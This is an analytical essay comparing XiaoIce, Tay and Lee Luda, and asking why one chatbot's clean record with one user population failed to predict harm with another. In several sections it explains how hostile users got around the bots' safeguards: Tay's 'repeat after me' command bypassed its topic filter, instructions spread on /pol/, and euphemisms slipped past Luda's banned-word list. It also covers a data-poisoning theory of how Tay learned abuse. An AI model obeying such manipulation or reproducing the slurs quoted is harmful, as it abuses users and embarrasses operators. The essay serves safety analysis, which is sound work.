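# How a chatbot's safe record with one user population failed to predict another

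## Three chatbots and the question they raise

XiaoIce, Tay and Lee Luda were social chatbots, programs that people talk to mainly for company or amusement. Microsoft released XiaoIce in China in May 2014 and Tay in the United States in March 2016. The South Korean company Scatter Lab released Lee Luda in December 2020. XiaoIce had about 40 million users by the time Tay appeared, and Microsoft was pleased enough with it to try a similar chatbot with American users. Tay went offline in less than a day and Luda in under three weeks, both after their hateful replies became public.

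Microsoft compared Tay with XiaoIce in its apology, and Korean commentators compared Luda with Tay within days of the first complaints. These comparisons raise a practical question about how far a developer can predict a chatbot's behavior with new users from its good behavior with earlier ones.

### The chatbots

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China on 29 May 2014. Its developers, Zhou, Li and colleagues, write in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) that they built it mainly as a companion with which users would form long-term emotional ties. Its persona was an 18-year-old girl who was reliable, affectionate and funny. Users in China reached it through the messaging and social media services WeChat, QQ and Weibo. Microsoft later released it in Japan, the United States, India and Indonesia, in some places under another name, and it was still running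 in all five countries in July 2018.

Microsoft's research division and its Bing search team created Tay and released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Peter Lee, who headed the research division, wrote in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) that the company had made it to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft also wanted to study how people converse with a machine. Tay's character was a young woman, 19 years old according to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* (2017). Within a day, hostile users had gotten it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it and apologized.

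Scatter Lab launched the chatbot Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda) on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 (Hwang, *'AI Iruda' Developer, "Considering Temporary Service Suspension"... Statement Scheduled for This Afternoon*). Its character was a 20-year-old female college student, and *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (The Korea Herald, 2021) reports that the company wanted chatting with it to feel like messaging a real person. Users soon posted screenshots of sexual conversations with Luda and of its contemptuous remarks about lesbians. On 11 January 2021, the company announced that it would take Luda down for repairs. South Korea's privacy regulator later imposed penalties of 103.3 million won over the private messages Scatter Lab had used to build it.

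### Users, threats and harm

A user population is the people who use a chatbot in a given country, language, age group and service, including those who mean it harm. The young Americans who wrote to Tay on Twitter and the Koreans who wrote to Luda on Facebook Messenger were two such populations. Luda's users were a mixed group. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, collected 639 screenshots of Luda conversations that users had posted to a Korean message board in the first eight days of January 2021. About 42 percent showed friendly or romantic talk, and about 23 percent showed what the researchers counted as hostile talk: hate speech or inflammatory political topics, and sexual harassment or perversion.

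A hostile user is someone who deliberately tries to make a chatbot produce harmful or embarrassing output, or who abuses it. For example, one poster in that sample coaxed a sexual reply out of Luda without using any openly obscene words. A person who asks an ordinary question and gets a hateful answer is not a hostile user.

The threat from a user population depends on what its hostile users want to do to a chatbot, what they are able to do, and what they are likely to try. Some of Luda's users wanted sexual conversations. They were able to have them because euphemisms got past the list of banned words, as Choi reported in *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy* for the newspaper Asia Economy. Further attempts were likely because users were asking one another for methods online and getting them. If any one of these is missing, the threat is smaller, even if the users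 are just as hostile.

The harm rate is the share of conversations that end in a harmful output. If 50 conversations in 100,000 do, the rate is 0.05 percent. The 23 percent in the Luda sample is not a harm rate, because the researchers sorted conversations chiefly by what the user wrote, regardless of Luda's reply, and because the people who posted the conversations chose what to show. *Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (2022), a companion paper by the same researchers, acknowledges this selection bias and warns against generalizing from one small community to all of Luda's users.

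A safe record is a period of public use in which people reported few or no harmful outputs or incidents, under a stated definition of harm. It is weaker evidence than a known harm rate because it omits harm that nobody reports, such as a vile reply that its only reader never mentions.

### How the chatbots worked

A persona is the fictional character a chatbot presents, with an age, sex and manner. The three personas here were nearly alike, all women between 18 and 20. In one exchange quoted by Zhou and colleagues, a user asks XiaoIce whether it was also 18 last year, and it replies that it made a wish to stay 18 forever. Lee Jae-woong, a Korean entrepreneur, objected in The Korea Times (2021) that a woman of Luda's age easily becomes a target of sexual harassment in Korean society and that the developers should have chosen differently. Since XiaoIce had much the same persona, his objection,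 if it is right, applies to the combination of the persona and its users.

A retrieval-based chatbot picks its reply from a store of existing sentences rather than writing a new one. XiaoIce began this way. When a user writes a message, the software searches a database of past exchanges, collects up to 400 candidate replies, scores them for relevance and fit with the persona, and picks at random among those above a set score. For a user who has failed an exam, one highly rated candidate is "At least you don't have to wonder if you can pass." Limiting the chatbot to stored sentences is less safe than it sounds because, as Zhou and colleagues concede, even a plain "Yes" can offend when it answers the wrong question.

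A filter is a rule or classifier that blocks or replaces certain inputs or replies. Scatter Lab gave Luda a filter that refused a list of words and expressions, and kept adding to the list while the service ran. The company's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, admitted that keywords could not stop every inappropriate conversation.

Live learning means changing a chatbot's later replies based on what users say to it, without human review in between. Microsoft advertised Tay along these lines. Its website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, and Fortune (2016) repeated the promise on launch day. When critics compared Luda with Tay, Kim distinguished the two by saying that human labelers at Scatter Lab would first mark what was acceptable and what was not. He added that he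 did not know exactly how Microsoft had trained Tay, and Microsoft did not specify this in its apology.

XiaoIce is harder to categorize. Its developers reused users' conversations so heavily that 70 percent of its replies came from its own past exchanges, but they filtered those conversations first, at least partly with automatic classifiers.

| | XiaoIce | Tay | Luda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of replies | A store of human conversations and, later, of its own; from 2017 also a program that composes new replies | A model that Microsoft trained in part on anonymized public data (Fortune) | A "response DB" of private messages from KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging service |
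| Use of what users wrote | Developers filtered it and reused it as replies | Microsoft used it to refine later replies (Harvard) | Scatter Lab planned to have labelers review it first (Choi) |
| Filter | A hand-written reply in place of an answer to improper input | "A lot of filtering", of a kind that Microsoft did not specify | A list of banned words and expressions (The Korea Herald) |

The entry on Luda's replies is based on a note by the law firm Shin & Kim on the regulator's decision, *개인정보보호위원회의 ‘이루다’ 제재처분에 비추어 본 비정형 데이터 활용에 관한 법적 쟁점* (2021). This note is the best evidence for classifying Luda as retrieval-based.

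### The inference

The inference under examination runs: the chatbot did no notable harm among these users, so a similar one will do none among those.

In his apology for Tay, Peter Lee wrote that the "great experience" with XiaoIce had led Microsoft to wonder whether such a program would be "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment". He did not explicitly say that Microsoft had expected Tay to be safe because XiaoIce had been. He also listed filters, user studies with diverse groups and stress tests, so Microsoft was not relying on XiaoIce's record alone. Motherboard came closer to that inference in its account of the apology, which explained that Microsoft could have overlooked Twitter's abusiveness because XiaoIce had not met the kind of abuse that Tay did. This is a journalist's reconstruction, and a plausible one. The failure clearly surprised Microsoft, since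 Lee called it a "critical oversight" and took responsibility for not having seen the possibility ahead of time.

Scatter Lab's Kim, by contrast, said on 8 January 2021 that the company had fully expected people to treat the chatbot in socially unacceptable ways, and that it knew this from running earlier services. He too was predicting new users' behavior from that of past users, but his prediction was pessimistic. His claim should be treated with some caution because he made it only after the abuse had become public. Still, the banned words that Luda had from the start suggest that the company had foreseen at least part of the abuse. It is much less clear whether the company had also foreseen that Luda would express disgust at lesbians; it apologized for those remarks and promised to prevent more of them.

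### Three separate questions

When a chatbot is released in a new country, it helps to ask separately whether the new users will like it, whether it will misbehave with ordinary users, and whether hostile users can make it misbehave, because a good record in another country can seem to answer all three questions.

Lee's word "captivating" concerns whether people will like a chatbot, and the evidence about XiaoIce is strongest on that question. Its developers judged success by the number of active users and the average number of conversational turns per session. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* collects press accounts of young Chinese people who turned to XiaoIce when they were heartbroken or out of work, and who often told it that they loved it. This is good evidence of XiaoIce's appeal but poor evidence of its safety, because cruel turns count toward the average just as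 kind ones do.

A chatbot can misbehave with ordinary users without anyone meaning harm. Cho and colleagues found conversations in which Luda was the first to raise controversial topics, with users who weren't trying to test it. In others, a user mentioned something ordinary, such as the address for a chicken delivery, and Luda replied with what looked like somebody's private information. Faults like these tend to appear in normal use, so a long safe record under heavy use is evidence against them, at least for users who talk about similar things in a similar way.

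Hostile users are different because they look for the replies that the developer failed to block. If a filter catches 999 out of 1,000 offensive phrasings, people who use such phrasings by chance will rarely get past it. A hostile user can keep trying until they find the one it misses, then post it on a message board for every reader to use.

A chatbot's overall harm rate can depend heavily on how many of its conversations are with hostile users. Suppose a chatbot produces a harmful output in 1 of every 10,000 conversations with ordinary users and in 1 of every 10 with hostile ones. If hostile users account for 1 in 1,000 conversations, the overall harm rate is about 2 in 10,000. If they account for 1 in 10, it is about 1 in 100, roughly fifty times higher, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. A developer who had seen only the lower rate could not work out the higher one without knowing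 how often the chatbot produces harmful outputs with hostile users.

A conversation does not always show what the user intended. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, Koreans argued over whether to blame Scatter Lab for failing to filter hateful remarks or the people who had misused Luda. Lee Jae-woong blamed the company and posted a screenshot in which someone asks Luda why it dislikes lesbians and Luda replies with a string of disgusted remarks. That person may have been trying to provoke an offensive reply, or may have been surprised by something Luda had said earlier. Trained readers also have trouble judging such cases. When three researchers on Cho's team independently judged what each poster had intended, their agreement was 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

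## What XiaoIce's safe record in China consisted of

XiaoIce had been in public use for almost 22 months when Microsoft released Tay. Microsoft had impressive figures on how many people used XiaoIce and how long they talked to it, but there is much less data on harm. Zhou and colleagues, who give the fullest account of XiaoIce, describe filters against offensive replies but do not report how many such replies got through or how many users tried to provoke them.

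### How many people used it

Microsoft said in its apology for Tay that about 40 million people were using XiaoIce in China. Business Insider's *Microsoft taught a computer to make 'chit chat'* called the same 40 million "followers", which is a weaker claim, since a person can follow an account without writing to it. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, reported for Fortune that XiaoIce chatted with 15 million of its 40 million followers on Weibo. This could mean that only 15 million people, fewer than four in ten of those in Microsoft's figure, had ever chatted with it, or that others had chatted with it outside Weibo.

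Zhou and colleagues give 20 million active users for the August 2015 version. By "active" they mean subscribed, so this figure too may include people who rarely or never wrote. The figure is compatible with the 40 million given for the following March, because the number of users was growing fast and the developers reported 150 million for August 2016.

Other figures are harder to reconcile. *Much more than a chatbot* (Spencer, 2018), an article on Microsoft's news site, credits XiaoIce with 660 million "online users" and then quotes a Microsoft executive on its 30 billion conversations with "100 million friends". *Microsoft, Tencent in chatbot spat* (Global Times, 2014) reports that in June 2014 Microsoft claimed nearly 1.5 million users after three days. Microsoft later said 1.5 million was the number of invitations to chat groups in that period.

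The word "conversation" is also ambiguous. The developers count 30 billion "conversation pairs", each a message and a reply, so the executive's 30 billion conversations were probably single exchanges. The choice of unit affects any estimate of safety. If one of the 20 exchanges in a session is harmful, the harm rate is 1 in 20 per exchange but 1 in 1 per session.

The best evidence of safety in these figures is that users had publicly posted more than 6 million XiaoIce sessions by August 2015. If XiaoIce had often produced racist abuse, some of it would probably have appeared in those posts. But users chose which sessions to post, and they posted only a small share. The developers report 10 billion conversations by the same date. If each conversation was a single exchange, and a session ran to between 5 and 19 exchanges, users had posted roughly 0.3 to 1.1 percent of their sessions.

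None of this experience came from American users. Zhou and colleagues list launches only in China and Japan before the United States launch in August 2016, five months after Tay.

### What turns per session measured

The developers' main measure of success was conversation-turns per session, averaged over millions of users and usually over one to six months. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) proposed the same measure of success for social chatbots in general. The table gives the values Zhou and colleagues report for each version.

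| Version | Countries | Active users | Turns per session | New method of replying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | China | 2.9 million | 5 | Retrieval of stored sentences |
| July 2014 | China | 5 million | 7 | None listed |
| August 2015 | China, Japan | 20 million | 19 | None listed |
| August 2016 | China, Japan, US | 150 million | 23 | Specialized chat about music and films |
| August 2017 | As above, plus India and Indonesia | 500 million | 23 | A program that composes replies |
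| July 2018 | As above | 660 million | 23 | Models of empathy |

The version of XiaoIce in service when Tay appeared averaged 19 turns per conversation. The developers found an average of 9 in conversations between people, and digital assistants averaged 1 to 3.

People whom a chatbot regularly insults tend to leave, and the average number of turns over several months will fall. The rise from 5 turns to 19 is therefore mild evidence that most ordinary users did not find XiaoIce offensive.

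Counting turns can rate a hostile conversation above a friendly one. Someone who gets a slur out of a chatbot on the 41st attempt contributes 41 turns, while someone who asks two friendly questions and leaves contributes 2. Zhou and colleagues print a conversation in which a user calls XiaoIce stupid, shameless, a liar and a rogue over more than 30 turns, and present it as an example of XiaoIce winning the user's trust. They may well be right, because much of the abuse is playful and the user writes of falling in love with XiaoIce. But a count of turns could not distinguish this user from one who meant the insults.

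Microsoft knew before it launched Tay that people insulted XiaoIce. *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* (Wang, 2016), a Nautilus article by the manager of the Microsoft group behind XiaoIce, appeared seven weeks before the launch. It opens with a July 2014 interview in which a journalist asks XiaoIce why it doesn't get mad when so many people make fun of it and insult it. Since many people were rude to XiaoIce, Motherboard's statement that it never experienced the kind of abuse that plagued Tay can be true only of the particular kind of attack Tay faced.

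### How XiaoIce chose a reply

Suppose a user writes, "I have a pain in my stomach." The software first rewrites any message that doesn't make sense on its own, for example by replacing "him" with the name of a singer the user mentioned earlier. It then searches the paired database, a store of messages and their replies, for messages similar to the new one in wording or meaning. The replies to those messages become the candidates for its response.

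The developers filled the store in advance with exchanges from social networks, forums, bulletin boards and news comments. Gao (2014), in *Microsoft cries 'murder' after suspension of Xiaobing robot*, put the initial stock at about 15 million snippets. The developers admitted to China Daily that XiaoIce could be too talkative and cynical because it had learned its language online, where explicit sexual expressions are common.

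Filtering was meant to deal with this. Software labels each exchange with its topic, emotion, opinion and available information about the speaker, among other things, and keeps only those whose replies are empathetic and suit the persona. It also removes exchanges with personal information, garbled text, spelling mistakes or "inappropriate content". Zhou and colleagues do not define "inappropriate content", so readers cannot tell whether it covers racial insults, political remarks or both.

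A ranking program then scores the candidates on relevance, persona, fit with the conversation so far, and how closely the stored message matches the new one. The developers trained it on replies marked from 0 to 2. For the message about stomach pain, "Exercise is good for your health" got 0, "Have you been drinking hot water?" got 1, and "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" got 2.

These marks mostly measure whether a reply will keep the user talking, and none specifically measures offensiveness. An offensive reply would often score badly on persona. But if a racist question got past the other checks, a reply that cheerfully agreed with it could score well on relevance.

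When the search finds nothing usable, or the user's message contains improper content, XiaoIce gives a reply that a person wrote in advance, such as "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?" This is probably the strongest protection against hostile users, because a hand-written reply is harmless in most contexts, but it works only if the software detects that the message is improper.

Another program determines when to change the subject, to keep users from getting bored. It reacts to dull messages such as "OK", to replies that add nothing new, and to cases where XiaoIce has just used a hand-written fallback reply because it had no valid candidate. It picks a new topic from a list of popular discussions based on how well the topic fits the conversation, how fresh and popular it is, whether it matches the user's interests, and how often other users have taken it up. This probably helped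 with provocation too, since a user whose message had drawn a fallback reply was more likely to get a new topic. But the developers tested the program only for engagement, and found that it added half a turn to the average session.

### What already existed in March 2016

Zhou and colleagues describe XiaoIce largely as it stood in 2018, after several rounds of changes. XiaoIce used retrieval from the start. In 2014, the South China Morning Post's *WeChat, Microsoft trade fire over 'killing' of chatbot* described it as simulating conversation from "pre-stored data".

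In the August 2017 version, the developers added the program that composes replies word by word, to handle topics that the store did not cover. Judges gave the lowest mark to 67 percent of its replies when it worked alone, compared with 35 percent for retrieval alone and 23 percent for the two combined. Microsoft's experience of XiaoIce by March 2016 was therefore overwhelmingly with a chatbot that repeated existing sentences, and was little guide to how a chatbot that composed its own would behave.

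The filters are harder to date. The software that labels exchanges for persona fit belongs to a module that, according to Zhou and colleagues, Microsoft released in July 2018, but they also describe improving it, which implies an earlier version. Microsoft was certainly selecting data before then. Di Li, who managed XiaoIce at Microsoft, told Spencer that from the beginning his team had discarded data from users who wanted facts or simple tasks, and kept data that would help build an attractive personality. Because this selected for appeal, it would remove factual questions more reliably than racist jokes.

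Some outside evidence suggests that XiaoIce could handle provocation at the time. MSPoweruser's *Unlike Tay, Microsoft's Chinese AI bot knows how to deal with racist comments* reports a test one user ran soon after Microsoft withdrew Tay. The user sent XiaoIce a photograph of Hitler and asked whether he was handsome, and it replied, "I'm fine." When asked for its impression of Jews, it asked whether the user had to teach it bad things. When the user wrote that all Uyghurs were terrorists, it called the user an idiot who would only take a screenshot of the answer.

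XiaoIce did well with the sort of prompts that had undone Tay, but this was one person sending a handful of fairly blunt messages. Far more attempts, including indirect ones, would be needed to show how the filters held up against people determined to beat them.

### Why reusing conversations made filtering important

After the launch in May 2014, the developers began adding XiaoIce's own conversations to the store. By May 2018 these came to more than 30 billion exchanges and supplied most of its replies. It is unclear how far this had gone by March 2016. In early June 2014, Microsoft, defending itself against privacy complaints, told the Chinese public that XiaoIce's answers had nothing to do with chat records, according to Global Times. This may have been true at the time.

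Reuse can spread an offensive reply from one user to another. If a user gets XiaoIce to give an offensive reply and the filter misses it, the exchange goes into the store. XiaoIce may then give the same reply to another user who writes something similar, and that exchange can enter the store too. Zhou and colleagues do not specify whether users' own sentences could also become replies. If so, a user could introduce an offensive reply just by sending an offensive message.

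Even a small share of bad exchanges is a large number at this scale. If 1 in 10,000 of the 30 billion exchanges were offensive, that would be 3 million, and a filter that caught 80 percent of them would leave 600,000 in the store.

The 80 percent figure is realistic. Zhu (2020), in *Research on sensitive content recognition for chat robot*, combined a list of sensitive words with machine learning to clean questions and answers collected from the Chinese web. The method caught 80 percent of the sensitive content but kept only 60 percent of the acceptable material. XiaoIce did not use Zhu's system, and Microsoft may have done better. Microsoft could at least filter strictly, since a developer with billions of exchanges can discard 40 percent of the harmless ones and still have plenty left.

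### Topics that XiaoIce avoided

In November 2016, eight months after Tay, Microsoft confirmed that XiaoIce had "filtering on a range of topics." The company would not tell Lui which topics when asked (*Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*, 2016). The week before, CNNMoney and China Digital Times had reported that XiaoIce avoided questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre, a mocking nickname for President Xi Jinping, and Donald Trump.

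When asked about toppling the Communist Party, XiaoIce replied that it would be stupid to answer because the user would take a screengrab. It made nearly the same joke in its answer about Uyghurs. Microsoft may have used one set of evasive replies for both political and racist messages. If so, the filter that kept XiaoIce out of trouble with the authorities also helped keep it from racism.

The evasions go back to XiaoIce's first month. In *Meet Xiaobing, the (Fun? Annoying? Creepy?) Chatbot Taking Over China's Weibo* (2014), a Global Voices writer asked XiaoIce to name China's recent leaders or its Nobel Peace Prize winner, and it replied that it had no idea and did not want to hear about it. A filter may have produced this reply, or XiaoIce may have had no suitable answer stored.

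XiaoIce's record was clean partly because it declined to discuss certain subjects. The record does not show what XiaoIce would have said about them if a user had found a phrasing that its filter missed.

### The removals from WeChat and QQ

XiaoIce, which many reports call Xiaobing, was removed from a major Chinese service twice between 2014 and 2017. The first time was on 1 June 2014, three days after its launch, when Tencent deleted it from WeChat. Microsoft had registered 100,000 XiaoIce accounts there, according to the South China Morning Post. Tencent accused it of mass-registering junk accounts and imitating human users, and cited users' worries that their chats might leak. Microsoft denied the accusations and claimed that XiaoIce's privacy protection was stricter than WeChat's.

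Reports by Gao and Global Times in the same week confirm the removal and the quarrel but don't establish who was right. One analyst told Global Times that Tencent was protecting its market position. The South China Morning Post's headline also mentions concerns about foul language, although Tencent's reported statements focus on spam and privacy.

XiaoIce used foul language when it reappeared on Weibo later that month. When asked about Tencent's founder, it answered "Grass Mud Horse", a well-known Chinese pun on an obscene insult. Zhou Hongyi, who ran the Chinese technology company 360, complained that XiaoIce was filling Weibo's comments with flirting, nonsense and insults. The Global Voices writer found XiaoIce amusing but thought Zhou's frustration was understandable. XiaoIce's record was not clean even in its first month if an obscene insult to a named person counts as harm.

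The second removal came in August 2017. Tencent had added XiaoIce and another chatbot, BabyQ, to QQ that March, and users then shared screenshots of politically unwelcome answers. The harshest came from BabyQ, developed by the Chinese company Turing Robot. The BBC's *Chinese chatbots shut down after anti-government posts* quotes BabyQ asking whether "such a corrupt and incompetent political regime" could live forever. XiaoIce's answer, "My China dream is to go to America," was much milder.

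Early reports from that week disagree about whether XiaoIce was taken down along with BabyQ. BusinessLIVE's *Chatterbox China chatbots go rogue* (2017), reprinted from the Financial Times, reported that BabyQ was gone on Wednesday, 2 August, but XiaoIce was still answering. By the next day, the Chinese news site Sina was reporting that both were suspended, according to Goldkorn's *Naughty chatbots and China's smoke-filled room* (2017). Tencent then confirmed to Reuters that it had taken both offline for "adjustments", but would not explain why (Li and Jourdan, 2017, *Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas*). Most likely, XiaoIce was taken down within a day or so after BabyQ because of the political answers, although Tencent never gave that reason.

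This happened more than a year after Microsoft released Tay, so it was not part of XiaoIce's record at that point. But it clearly shows that a reply can be harmful by one definition and harmless by another. An American company would hardly count a wish to visit America as a safety failure, but for a Chinese service answerable to the censors, it was apparently serious enough to take a popular chatbot offline.

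XiaoIce remained available on WeChat that week, where it told Li and Jourdan that it was "too young to understand" Chinese politics. Its caution did not keep it there permanently. The South China Morning Post later reported that Tencent had banned XiaoIce a third time for breaking a rule on public accounts, but did not disclose how it had broken the rule.

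## How Microsoft moved from XiaoIce to Tay, and how Tay was attacked

The best source on how XiaoIce led to Tay is the apology Peter Lee posted on Microsoft's blog on 25 March 2016, two days after Tay's launch. Reporters were already asking why Microsoft had released Tay without better safeguards, so Lee had reason to stress how carefully the company had prepared. Still, his post describes those preparations in more detail than anything else Microsoft published at the time.

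### What XiaoIce contributed to the decision

In a post on Microsoft's blog, Lee presents Tay as a first attempt to find out whether a chatbot like XiaoIce would be as captivating outside China. Microsoft therefore did not assume that Americans would like what Chinese users liked. Lee never discusses whether XiaoIce's good behavior would carry over, so it is harder to tell whether the company had the same doubt about safety.

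XiaoIce's popularity had encouraged Microsoft, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) described the company as hoping to repeat XiaoIce's success.

On the day Tay launched, Fortune reported that Lee had told a conference earlier that month that Microsoft was not ready to put XiaoIce's techniques into Cortana, its digital assistant. He may have been worried about accuracy rather than offensive replies. Whatever the reason, almost two years of heavy use in China had not convinced Microsoft that the techniques were ready for a product people relied on. Microsoft seems to have held Tay, a research project meant for entertainment, to a lower standard.

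Lee does not mention XiaoIce when he describes the filters, user studies and stress tests. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a University of Texas case study, reprints the passage, in which Lee says Microsoft invited a larger group only after it "got comfortable with how Tay was interacting with users". By his account, the company's confidence came from trials of Tay itself.

Lee writes that the stress tests were "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". Testing whether people enjoy talking to a chatbot is a poor way to find out whether someone can make it praise Hitler. The user studies may have had a similar gap, since a group can be diverse in age, sex, race and region without including anyone who wants to embarrass Microsoft. If so, the studies, like XiaoIce's record, were good evidence about ordinary users but weak evidence about hostile ones.

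Lee claims that Microsoft had prepared for "many types of abuses", but he does not list them. There is no public record of how many people took part in the studies, whether Microsoft asked any of them to attack Tay, what the filters blocked, or who approved the launch. There is also no public record of anyone at Microsoft citing XiaoIce's clean history as a reason to test less.

XiaoIce was therefore clearly a reason Microsoft launched Tay. The idea that XiaoIce's record showed Tay would be safe was probably no more than a background assumption, but it could have made a serious attack seem less likely than it was.

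### How similar Tay was to XiaoIce

In *Talking to Bots*, Neff and Nagy (2016) connect the two chatbots more closely, writing that Microsoft based Tay on XiaoIce's technology and that "the same code" behaved well on Chinese social networks but became a "racist sociopath" among American internet users. If they are right, Tay's release was close to a controlled experiment in which the chatbot stayed the same and the users changed.

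Calling Tay a copy of XiaoIce would be an overstatement, and Neff and Nagy in one passage describe the code more cautiously as "functionally similar". The two bots could share a method of choosing replies without sharing the replies. XiaoIce's developers claimed that its stored scenarios covered 51 percent of common human conversations, but those conversations were in Chinese, so Microsoft had to find new material for Tay. Neff and Nagy mention one American source, the banter of a handful of improvisational comedians. A list of banned Chinese words would also have been useless in English.

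The personas also differed in manner. Microsoft advertised Tay as having "zero chill", slang for a complete lack of restraint, and offered "fun but honest" comments on users' selfies. Walker (2016) wrote in the magazine Reason that the company should not have been shocked at how people responded to that invitation.

### The order of events on 23 March

The contemporary reports appear to use different time zones. Know Your Meme's *Tay AI* gives 8:14 am for the first tweet and about 2 pm Eastern time for the first post about Tay on /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous message board site 4chan. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) gives 11:00 am for the first /pol/ thread, without naming a time zone. The two /pol/ times agree if the blog was using Pacific time, as it does in its own updates. The table converts the blog's times to Eastern.

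| Eastern time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8:14 am | Tay's first tweet | Know Your Meme |
| About 2 pm | First thread about Tay on /pol/ | Both |
| About 7:50 pm | A Twitter user discovers that Tay will obey "repeat after me" | Exploring Possibility Space |
| 7:55 pm | Someone posts instructions on /pol/, with an example | Exploring Possibility Space |
| About midnight | Tay signs off | Know Your Meme |

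Tay seems to have been harmless in the morning. An NPR reporter whose article appeared on Public Radio Tulsa (2016) found talking to it futile. At one point it asked whether "Gluten Free" was a human religion.

The /pol/ thread changed the kind of messages Tay received. It drew 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots of conversations, many of them about Hitler or Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. For almost six hours, according to Exploring Possibility Space, the thread's users tried things more or less at random. They got many replies that amused them but had no reliable way to make Tay write what they wanted.

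Users could get Tay to post offensive remarks by telling it to "repeat after me." BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* shows an exchange in which a user tries to provoke an anti-Semitic remark and Tay replies that it isn't one to comment on such issues. The user then tells Tay to repeat the remark, and it does. Most likely, a filter detected the topic in the first message but did not check the text that Tay was about to repeat.

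Users also exploited a game in which Tay circled a face in a picture and added a caption, by sending it photographs of Hitler. XiaoIce had a similar ability to comment on pictures, which Chinese users mostly tried on their meals and dogs. The long, harmless use of that feature in China did not prevent users elsewhere from misusing Tay's.

The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) puts Tay's last tweet of the night, which said that humans needed sleep, just past midnight Eastern time. Know Your Meme gives 8:14 am for the first tweet but does not specify the time zone. If that time is also Eastern, Tay ran for about 16 hours. If it is Pacific, Tay ran for only about 13, but The Verge describes contradictory tweets spread over 15 hours. The 18 hours sometimes reported would require Tay to have run until after 2 am, and "less than 24 hours" is correct but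 imprecise.

Tay tweeted more than 96,000 times, or about 100 times a minute. Neff and Nagy give a figure of about 93,000 for the end of April, and deletions by Microsoft could explain the difference. Nobody has published a count of the abusive tweets, so Tay's harm rate is unknown. Screenshots prove that Tay posted very offensive things, but not whether it did so in 1 conversation in 10 or 1 in 1,000.

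### Whether Tay had filters

Ingram (2016) claimed in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* that Tay had no filters on specific terms. But Lee wrote that Tay had a lot of filtering, and BuzzFeed's sources at Microsoft mentioned some filters for vulgarity and the like.

Tay's behavior supports a position between these. It sometimes declined to discuss a subject, as in the exchange above. On Gamergate, it first gave one user a reply that seemed sympathetic, then began sending nearly identical replies condemning the campaign. The repetition suggests that someone had written the answer in advance. Yet Tay would repeat a call for genocide, so whatever filters it had did not cover the most important cases.

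The Washington Post took the Gamergate replies as a sign that Tay's staff were stepping in while it was live. Exploring Possibility Space attributed them to a rule Microsoft had built in. If staff stepped in, they were watching Tay closely enough to correct it on one subject and still left it online. If the rule existed beforehand, Microsoft had foreseen an attack involving Gamergate and had protected Tay better on that subject than on neo-Nazism.

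### Repetition or learning

In most early explanations, Tay had learned to be racist. Microsoft encouraged this view in its first statement by attributing the inappropriate replies to Tay's learning and to the kind of interactions people were having with it. BuzzFeed similarly wrote that users fed Tay poisonous language until it produced such language on its own.

The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had told it to repeat. Tay did not have to learn anything to produce these, because a program that obeys such a command will post a slur on the first attempt, however polite its other users have been.

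Tay also produced offensive replies that were not copies. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." It called Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, a hero in one tweet and denied that she was a real woman in another. A reporter for MIT Technology Review questioned whether Tay could summarize an encyclopedia entry when it had failed to choose between two singers. Tay replied that one of them, Taylor Swift, "rapes us daily."

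These replies show that Tay could be offensive without being told to repeat something, but they don't show where the offensiveness came from. Tay could have learned a phrase from hostile users that day, or Microsoft could have left the phrase in the public data used to train Tay. Tay could also have joined harmless pieces into an ugly sentence. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* explains that this can happen when a program recognizes a word as a noun and draws associations from both its original and later material without understanding any of it. The Gervais reply links atheism, totalitarianism and Hitler in a way that makes no sense even as propaganda, so it looks like this sort of accident.

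Showing live learning would require an abusive phrase that a hostile user introduced and that Tay later used, unprompted, with someone else. Exploring Possibility Space originally claimed that this had happened, but withdrew the claim the same day after a search for examples found none. Know Your Meme says Tay began raising /pol/'s themes with people who had not mentioned them, but gives no example traceable to an earlier user.

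MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems kept by the American nonprofit MITRE, contains the strongest statement of the theory that Tay learned abuse from its users. According to its entry on Tay, as reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, Tay used its conversations as training data, and hostile users exploited this by filling that data with abuse through "repeat after me". Tay then repeated the abuse to innocent users without prompting, according to the entry.

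This mechanism is possible, but the entry gives little evidence that it operated. An earlier version, preserved in Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, lists only two sources, Lee's post and a later IEEE Spectrum article. Lee makes the general remark that AI systems "feed off" good and bad interactions, but he does not claim that the attack changed Tay's training data. The entry's account of "repeat after me" is also essentially the one that Exploring Possibility Space abandoned in 2016.

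An anonymous commenter on that blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay at an early stage, insisted that it was a search engine and not AI. The claim deserves little weight by itself, but it fits Neff and Nagy's description of a program that searches stored conversations and ranks possible answers. Such a program can still learn as it runs if its operators let it add new conversations to the store.

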